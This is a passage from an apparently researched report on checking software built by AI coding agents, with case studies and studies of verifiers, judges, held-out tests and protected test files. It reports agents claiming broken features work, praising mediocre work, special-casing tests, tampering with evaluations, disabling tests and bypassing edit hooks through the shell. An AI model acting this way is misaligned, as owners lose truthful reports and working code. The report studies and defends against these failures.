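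The compiler also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced over 60. Carlini discloses this and calls it cheating. An owner who tested only whether Linux started would not have noticed, because the kernel starts either way. Repeating the test with GCC removed from the machine would have exposed the dependence.

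Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, later reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). The larger compiler in SpecBench, which accepted many invalid programs, came from the same model and may be a later version of Carlini's or a different one. Either way, its weakness fits the check Carlini describes, because building working software doesn't test how the compiler handles invalid programs.

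### A browser whose builds were failing

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that agents had written a web browser from scratch in close to a week. The result, FastRender, had over a million lines of code. Cursor divided hundreds of agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them and added their changes to the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers answered "mostly yes" to whether agents could keep such a project on track for days.

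Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. The blogger also went back through the latest 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). Recent pull requests were merged while the project's automatic builds were failing, although some of those failures came from errors in the build configuration rather than the browser.

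The browser did run at some point. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the engineer responsible published a week later, Willison (2026) mentions that he had tried the browser himself and taken screenshots. The 100 commits still show that the agents kept building on versions that didn't compile, and Cursor announced the result without pointing to a version that did.

A check was failing where anyone could see it, so this wasn't a silent failure. The loop carried on anyway, which breaks premise 2, that the agent must repair or undo every failing change. The blogger suspects that the agents never compiled the program, but an agent may have compiled its own copy successfully before other agents' changes arrived.

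Cursor's claim that workers caused few conflicts doesn't rule this out. Git reports a conflict when two people edit the same lines. If one worker on the shop renames `order_total` to `price_total` while another adds an invoice page that calls `order_total`, Git combines the changes without reporting a conflict, and the invoice page fails. With hundreds of workers, somebody has to test the combined version and stop further work until it passes, which slows every worker.

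### Two small projects that passed their tests

SAM is an open-source platform that starts a coding agent on a rented server and gives it a task. In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph, who runs the project, describes how agents used eight pull requests to rebuild the part of SAM that was meant to do this automatically. Raph directed the design and reviewed pull requests, and an automated reviewer examined each one. The user interface alone had 828 tests, all of which passed.

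On 28 February Raph submitted a real task for the first time. The system set up a server, prepared a workspace, recorded a session and marked the task as in progress. The logs showed no errors. After about half an hour he opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first instruction.

The function `createAgentSessionOnNode` only recorded that a session existed. The agent started only when somebody opened the session in a browser, which nobody does in an automatic run. Each of the eight pull requests dealt with one part and relied on another part to deliver the instruction. The specification was also wrong that the existing system for starting agents worked, because the old version had the same gap. So premise 1 was false before the first change, and the tests of individual parts couldn't reveal it. The fix took about 629 lines.

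Raph argues that agents make such gaps more likely because they follow a specification without questioning it and write many tests of individual parts, which inspire false confidence. This is plausible, but he offers no comparison with human teams, and people given the same eight tasks could have made the same mistake. An agent researched the code and wrote much of his article, so the explanation of what went wrong depends partly on that agent's reading of the code.

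*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes failures that were obvious on the screen, unlike SAM's, which was hard to see until somebody used the feature. An agent redesigned the festival pages of Meiklejohn's live-music site and reported 543 passing browser tests and no failures. It had also taken a screenshot and judged it fine. When Meiklejohn opened the published site, the banner at the top was a black rectangle because its colour code was invalid, and the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks because the agent had reused a component that ignored their click action. He reverted the change, and delivering the redesign took four more pull requests.

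Meiklejohn keeps a log of his agent's notable failures. In two weeks he recorded 56, and in 27 of them the agent had claimed that something worked when it didn't. He added 52 automatic safeguards in the same period, such as one that blocks an upload unless the tests have run since the latest commit. False claims made up 11 of 22 failures in the first week and 16 of 34 in the second. He concludes that each safeguard stops one kind of mistake and that he still has to try every feature himself. We can't tell from the log whether the safeguards reduced the failure rate, because he doesn't record how much work the agent did each week.

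### Ports and new products

A port has an advantage that most new products lack: the old program can supply the expected result for any input. If the shop's owner had the price function rewritten, a short test could compare the two versions:

```python
for quantity in range(1, 1001):
    assert new_order_total(5, quantity) == old_order_total(5, quantity)
```

This catches a changed discount threshold even if nobody thought to test an order of ten. But it also preserves the old version's faults, as did the earlier test that expected 50 for ten items. The miscounted list in Bun was a similar fault that survived the translation.

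A new program can have this advantage too. Agents wrote the C compiler from scratch, but GCC could compile the same files, and other people had already written thousands of tests for C. The advantage depends on whether correct answers exist outside the agents' own work and whether the loop uses them.

| Project | Correct answers from outside | Check on the agents' work | What exposed the main faults |
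|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | The Zig version and its tests | The full suite on six platforms | Use after the merge, at least in part |
| C compiler | GCC and existing compiler tests | Test suites and builds of real programs | Testing during the run |
| Browser | Web standards and other browsers | A judge agent, while builds were failing | An outsider's attempt to compile it |
| SAM | A specification with a gap | Tests of separate parts and automated review | The first real task |
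| Festival pages | A page design | Browser tests and a screenshot | A person opening the site |

The browser's output could be checked against other browsers, which display the same pages, but only when the program compiled. A reference also can't help with requirements that its tests don't cover. The Microsoft researchers' data table had a working original, and some agents matched it on nearly every test without using the requested library.

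A new feature such as SAM's has no reference program, so the owner has to supply the right answer. Often the simplest way is to use the feature once from beginning to end. Anthropic's game-maker experiment, covered in the next section, also had no reference program.

Five projects are too few to establish that references caused the difference in results. Bun also had a full-time expert, a stronger model and a far larger budget than SAM or the festival pages did.

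### What case reports leave out

People choose which projects to write about. Sumner began the port as a week's trial that he didn't expect to succeed, and on 5 May he was still suggesting in public that the code might never become part of Bun, according to Techzine. If the port had failed, it might have left only an abandoned branch in the project's history. Raph and Meiklejohn wrote because something had gone wrong. Combining the two kinds of report doesn't produce a typical failure rate. AI companies also have a commercial interest in impressive results, although Carlini and Sumner both describe faults in detail.

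Most reports give the number of failures but not the number of attempts. Meiklejohn's 27 false claims would be 27% of 100 completed tasks, or about 5% of 500. Even where the size of the job is known, as with Bun, the count includes only the faults somebody has found. Bun has 19 known regressions, but the total could be 20 or 60.

How quickly people find faults depends on how many use the program and in how many ways. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed that Claude Code uses it by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the switch. That is reasonable evidence that the functions Claude Code uses work, but weak evidence that the others do. A small shop whose customers rarely order exactly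 ten items could overcharge for those orders for months without a complaint.

Two separate searches for faults would give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose the developers find 12 faults in a finished program, an outside team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The outside team has found half of the faults the developers found. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 20 in total, and 4 are still unknown. This assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Silent failures tend to violate the second assumption, because a fault that one team has trouble noticing is usually hard for the other to notice too. The true number is therefore probably higher.

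## Independent checks and what they catch

A second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. If an agent misreads a shop's pricing rule and makes the same mistake in the price function and its test, the test passes, so the agent finds nothing wrong when it reviews its work. An independent check doesn't rely on the agent's reading of the task, its choice of tests or its final report.

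### Why an agent's review of its own work is weak evidence

Self-review can fail even when the agent understands the task. Sion and April point out that an agent can implement a requirement correctly and still test only the behaviour it had in mind. The code works, but no test will fail if a later session breaks the untested behaviour.

Anthropic reports that agents also tend to praise their own work confidently, even when it is plainly mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test gives a definite answer, but they showed poor judgement on tasks with verifiable results too.

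In *GameXpert-Bench*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents find faults that nobody has pointed out. They planted 19 to 27 faults in each of 50 working browser-game levels. In one version of the task, the agent received a list of every fault. In the other, it received only complaints about taste or presentation and a warning that other faults remained. A program then played the repaired game and counted a fault as repaired only if it was gone and the related behaviour that had worked before still worked.

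Every model did worse without the full list. The average score fell by 7.6 points for Claude Opus 5 and by 32.8 for Hy3, a model from Tencent. Stronger models generally lost less, but even Claude Opus 5 repaired every fault in only about 22 of the 100 tasks. In one run, Hy3 reported "All 13+2 verified" when it had repaired 1 of 22 faults. Hy3 was the weakest model whose records the researchers analysed, and a single run doesn't show how often agents make such claims.

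Some agents found additional faults but didn't fix them. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes explained planted faults as intentional design, and GLM 5.2 noticed that the enemies in one game didn't work but decided that fixing them would go beyond "minimal changes". An owner can reduce this problem by telling the agent to fix unlisted faults, or at least to report them.

### Tests from a fresh verifier

A verifier is a second agent that tests the program without seeing the first agent's conversation or tests. It can still misread the specification, but it doesn't start from the first agent's interpretation.

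Sion and April tested this arrangement on three small Python services after publishing their hypotheses and methods. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, built each service and wrote tests for it. A verifier using the same model then wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the code. They ran both sets of tests on 46 faulty versions of the services and repeated the experiment five times.

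The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the verifier's detected 95.4%. Most of the 46 faults were easy enough for both to detect. The verifier did better on 11, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. The two did equally well on one of the three services.

The builder's tests and the verifier differed on faults involving subtle interactions. One service let a customer safely repeat a payment request by sending the same key again. The key should have belonged to the customer, but a planted fault tied it to the login session, so someone who logged in again and retried could pay twice. Another fault affected how the service tracked a reader's place in a long list. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the verifier caught them 6 times out of 10.

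Reading the specification before the code seems to have helped. The tests that the verifier wrote from the specification alone caught faults in 27 cases where its later tests didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. The verifier also raised questions about points the researchers had deliberately left open, such as whether an empty payment key was valid.

The full verification used about 126,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per service, in addition to those used to build it. It also produced a few wrong tests. Depending on the verifier, between 0.7% and 2.3% of tests failed on correct code, mostly because they required something the specification left open. One wrong test is enough to stop a loop that requires all tests to pass. Even after the researchers corrected an error in their own test runner, that requirement would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The builder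 therefore needs a way to dispute a test, as it had in this study, and someone has to settle the dispute.

The planted faults measure whether the tests would catch a later regression. A verifier using GPT-5.5 detected 85.1% of them, no more than the builder's own tests did, so switching to another company's model didn't help here. The study used only one model from each company, so it can't separate the effect of the provider from the models' abilities. It also can't show whether a verifier catches a builder's misreading, because every program the builder wrote was correct.

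### An evaluator that uses the program

The deepest faults in the case reports appeared when somebody used the software. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that assigns this job to an agent. It divides the work among three agents:

- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It describes the product and its general design but avoids technical details, because a mistake there could spread through the whole program.
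- The generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviews its own work before handing it over.
- The evaluator opens the running program in a browser using Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers automatically. It clicks through the interface and tests the server and the database.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and the criteria for verifying that it's done. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree. The criteria can be very detailed. One sprint, for a game's level editor, had 27. For the shop, a criterion might be "a customer types a gift message, places the order and sees the message on the packing slip". This would catch a message box that doesn't save what the customer types.

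After the sprint, the evaluator tests the work against the criteria and grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives a description of what went wrong.

The engineer who designed the harness compared it with a single agent by asking both to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, with editors for levels and characters. When he started a game, though, the characters appeared but nothing responded to his controls. The code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this.

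The harness cost over 20 times as much. Its planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, and he could play the resulting game. But his character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and he got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment to work well. In early runs, it found real faults but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Its tests were also superficial and missed less obvious cases. The engineer read its logs, looked for decisions he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Even the improved evaluator missed some faults in features that took several steps to reach.

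With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the program only after the generator had finished a full build. He considered the evaluator an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could now do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a run of about four hours that cost $124 and built a music production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. In its second round, it found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing.

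This is one developer's account of a few runs, and he judged the results himself. The game-maker comparison also can't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the harness had a planner, a longer specification and a far larger budget. A better test would run the same harness with and without the evaluator, using the same specification and budget.

*GameXpert-Bench* gives firmer evidence that a person or tool needs to run the program. Chen and colleagues had 15 models each build 97 games. An evaluation agent looked in the code for expected events, such as a score increasing, and then tried to trigger them in the running game. In 5.3% of 43,081 cases, the code for the event existed but the event failed or only partly worked. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 17.3% for Seed-2.1-pro.

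More than half of these failures came from games that crashed or didn't load, so a start-up test would probably have caught many of them. Others appear only when someone plays the game, such as when it moves to the wrong state after a player wins. In another part of the benchmark, MiniMax-M3 wrote the requested interface but omitted one closing tag, so the browser showed a blank page even though the new code was in the file.

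### Build checks and a judge at Spotify

Spotify uses agents to change thousands of software components, so running a full evaluator on every change takes a lot of resources. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes two layers of checking that need fewer resources.

The first layer is a set of verifiers, ordinary programs that build the code, check its formatting and run its tests. The harness automatically selects them based on the project's files. The agent runs them with a single command and gets back a short success message or the most relevant errors, so it doesn't have to handle the details of each build system. The harness runs them all again before opening a pull request, and stops if any fail. This prevents the agent from submitting code that fails these checks, but it can't detect faults in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

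The second layer is a judge, a model that receives the original request and the diff. Spotify added it because some agents went beyond their instructions by restructuring code or disabling flaky tests. If an agent was asked to add a discount and deleted gift messages instead, the diff would show the deletion even if every remaining test passed.

Over thousands of sessions, Spotify's judge has vetoed about a quarter of the changes, and the agent has corrected course in about half of those cases. Spotify says it has not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many vetoes were justified or how many bad changes the judge approved.

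A judge that reads only the diff can also miss a fault in code that the agent didn't change. In SAM, eight pull requests each relied on another part of the system to deliver the agent's first instruction. A reviewer reading any one of them alone could reasonably approve it.

The judge's main strength is stopping changes that nobody requested, but this can also leave faults unrepaired. Some agents in *GameXpert-Bench* left faults in place because the request didn't mention them, and a strict judge would encourage this. One compromise is to let the agent report an unrelated fault without repairing it, so the owner can fix it or include it in a later task.

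### Detecting code that only fits the tests

A judge can also look for signs that an agent fitted its program to the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with held-out tests and with detecting edits to the test files. It used 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems, each requiring one short program. The agent could read and change both the test cases and the script that ran them, so it had several easy ways to cheat.

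The researchers hid up to 30% of each problem's test cases, but no more than ten. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, nine programs written by Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Five of the nine special-cased the tests or used a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were genuine attempts at a general solution that had a bug.

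Three programs by Claude Code that used such shortcuts also passed the hidden tests. A shortcut might compute the answer for small inputs and always return 0 for large ones, which passes if the correct answer for every large input in the tests is 0.

The judge read the problem and the final program. On the clear problems, a judge using GPT-5 caught every known case of reward hacking in the programs by Codex and Claude Code, and wrongly flagged one program. The one using GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. But the clear and less clear problems together had only 12 known cases among 308 programs, too few to rank the better judges. Apart from some spot checks, the researchers examined only programs that at least one method had flagged, so only a spot check could have found a cheat that every method missed.

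The check for edits to test files found that Gemini had changed the test script once and deleted it six times, but its program was correct in all seven cases. It probably deleted the scripts because it tends to clean up temporary files. An alert about a changed or deleted test file is therefore a reason to rerun the original tests, but it doesn't show that the program is wrong.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to the judge. This may not hold for large programs, for several reasons:

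- The hidden cases came at random from the same collection as the visible ones. In SpecBench, by contrast, the held-out tests combined features that the visible tests checked separately.
- A judge can read a whole LiveCodeBench solution at once. A compiler with 100,000 lines doesn't fit in that way, and a fault may arise from two distant files that each look reasonable.
- *EvilGenie* asks whether the agent cheated, whereas an owner also wants to know whether the program works. The four honest attempts count as false alarms for the benchmark, but their faults would matter to the owner.

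In an unattended run, held-out tests stop being independent if the harness sends every failure back to the agent, because the agent gradually learns what the tests contain. Sion and April reduced this problem by sending the builder an example of the wrong behaviour but not the test code. An owner can also keep a final set of tests that the loop never uses.

### Protecting the test files

The harness can stop an agent from altering the tests by keeping the official copy outside the agent's folder, where the agent can't write, and using that copy for the check that decides whether to continue. This is safer than a hook on the editing tools, which the agent can bypass with a shell command.

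Protecting only the test folder may not be enough, because pytest also reads configuration files that can make it skip some tests, and a test may call helper code elsewhere in the project. The harness should run the official tests with its own configuration and compare the list of tests that ran with the expected list.

According to a third-party summary of *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents working on machine-learning tasks often tampered with the evaluation in an ordinary workspace, and locking the evaluation files reduced this but took some extra computation. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only stopped agents from altering them, but agents could still pass by special-casing the inputs.

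Protection also makes legitimate changes harder. If the owner raises the discount threshold from 10 items to 20, the official test for 10 items has to change. The agent can propose the new version, but someone or something else must approve it. If nobody is available overnight, the harness can set that feature aside and continue with the others.

### Strengthening weak tests with mutations

A weak test still misses faults after it is protected from edits. Mutation-guided hardening improves the suite by giving a model a list of planted faults that the current tests miss and asking it to write tests that catch them.

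Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured the effect in an experiment whose plan was published in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote tests for a Python module, and a mutation tool identified the mutants those tests missed. The same model, now acting as a critic, received the exact change in each missed mutant and wrote more tests. The tool then ran the new tests to see which mutants they caught. The process ran for up to four rounds and stopped early if two rounds in a row caught nothing new.

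Otterson repeated this from five different starting suites for each of four modules. On average, the critic's tests caught 78% of the mutants that the first suite had missed (uncertainty interval 59% to 94%). This ranged from 50% on one module to 99% on another. Some of the remaining mutants may behave exactly like the original program, in which case no test could catch them.

Each additional mutant caught cost about 2.4 cents. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic, the cost fell to about 0.4 cents, and the critic caught a larger share of the mutants. Sion and April, by contrast, found that another company's model didn't help. But more than half of the difference in mutants caught between the two critics came from one run in which Claude's replies were unusable, once because of a formatting error and once because of a length limit. Neither study establishes whether using a second provider is generally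 better.

Such a comparison can easily go wrong. An earlier version of the experiment appeared to produce overwhelming evidence in favour of the other company's critic, because the harness had silently cut off Claude's longer replies and counted them as failures. After Otterson corrected this, the evidence was no longer statistically significant.

Hardening can't find faults that are already in the program, because it discards any test that fails on the current code. It can even protect them. If the shop's function is still faulty and a mutant happens to correct it, the critic is supposed to write a test that rejects the correction, such as the earlier one that expects 50 for ten items.

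Hardening is therefore safest after someone has checked the expected behaviour against the specification. It then protects correct code from later regressions, which is useful during a long run. Four modules, two of them from the experimenter's own projects, are too few to predict how much hardening would help elsewhere.

### Comparing the program with a reference

A new product may have no reference program like those used for the Bun port and the C compiler. Its last accepted version can still serve as a reference for behaviour that a change should not affect.

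After an agent adds gift messages, for example, the harness can send a thousand orders without messages to the old and new versions of the shop and compare the totals. Any difference needs an explanation. This can reveal regressions that no existing test covers, and it requires little beyond running both versions. In Dristi and Dwyer's study of refactoring, such comparisons exposed changes that the existing tests had missed. But the method can't test the gift messages themselves, and it treats any faults in the old version as correct behavior.

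A mature test suite from outside the project can provide some of the same checks. Lawson, in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, describes having an agent build IndexedDB, a standard way for websites to store data in a browser. He expected a version that passed nearly all the public Web Platform Tests to be almost free of faults, because browser developers had spent years adding tests for unusual cases. He notes that most companies have no comparable tests for their own software.

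### Human review at fixed points

Checks based on the specification can't show whether the specification describes what the owner wants. Sion and April therefore recommend that, before building starts, a person approve a list of what the program must demonstrate, and at the end decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the program. The final report should list what nobody has verified as well as what passed.

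Reviewing at fixed points takes much less time than reviewing every change. At five minutes each, reviewing 200 features takes almost 17 hours. Four half-hour reviews take two hours, but they have to concentrate on the most important decisions and parts of the program. The shop's owner might approve the rules and the list of permitted deletions at the start, then place some real orders once the checkout is ready and again before release.

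The timing also affects how much work it takes to fix a mistake. If the owner discovers a wrong discount rule before the agent builds invoices and refunds, only one function has to change. But an agent that waits all night for approval wastes the time that an unattended run was supposed to save. The owner can avoid this by deciding in advance which work may continue without approval.

The evidence for this schedule is limited. DoorDash engineers found something to change in 19 of 50 feature-flag cleanups, which suggests that review after automated checks is useful. Sion and April did not test their proposal with human reviewers, and say that someone still needs to study whether the reports they recommend improve release decisions.

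### When repeated reviews make the code worse

Lawson objects to repeating a combined set of checks until they find nothing. He argues that agents can find almost as many faults in a complex system as anyone asks for, so the cycle may never end. Each repair can also make the program more complicated. He compares such repairs to epicycles, the small circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to improve their predictions instead of reconsidering the whole model.

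In the shop, a reviewer might report that orders of exactly ten items get no discount. An agent could respond like this:

```python
if quantity > 10:
    total = total * 0.9
elif quantity == 10:
    total = total * 0.9
```

The totals are now correct, but the discount appears in two places. If the owner later raises it to 15% and an agent changes only the first line, orders of ten will again cost too much. Replacing `>` with `>=` would have solved the original problem without adding any code.

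Lawson bases his objection on his own experience rather than a measurement. Anthropic saw something similar when its evaluator gave repeated feedback on website designs. The code tended to become more complex in later rounds, and the engineer sometimes preferred a version from the middle of the run. Neither account shows how often this happens, and a loop that repaired only serious faults might avoid much of it.

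Human attention is also limited. Lawson finds it exhausting to think through one AI-generated fault report after another, and suspects that many programmers ignore all but the most serious. An owner can limit the number of review rounds and, before making another repair, ask whether a simpler design would remove the whole group of faults. The tests should run again after any simplification, because it can remove behaviour as well as faults.

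The table matches each check with the silent failure it is best suited to catch. "Measured" means a study tested the pairing, not that the check worked in every case.

| Check | Silent failure | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Faults that nobody has pointed out | Measured: results were worse without a list of faults | Misreadings and faults the agent considers out of scope |
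| Tests from a fresh verifier | Behaviour that the builder's tests miss | Measured on planted faults | Requirements missing from the specification |
| Evaluator that uses the program | Features that look complete but don't work | Not measured separately: one developer's account | Features it doesn't try |
| Judge that compares the diff with the request | Unrequested changes, such as disabled tests | Not measured: only veto rates are available | Faults outside the diff |
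| Judge that reads the program | Special-cased tests | Measured on short problems | Possibly faults spread across a large program |
| Held-out tests | Code fitted to the visible tests | Measured: useful on large programs, little gain on short ones | Behaviour that neither suite covers |
| Protected test files | Altered or deleted tests | Measured | Special-casing and weak tests |
| Deletion check | Whole files deleted as a repair | Measured | Deletions within a file |
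| Mutation-guided hardening | Gaps and weak assertions in the tests | Measured on planted faults | Faults already in the program |
| Comparison with a reference | Unintended changes to existing behaviour | Measured for refactoring small programs | New features and faults in the reference |
| Human review at fixed points | Misunderstood or missing requirements | Not measured | Anything the reviewer doesn't ask about or try |
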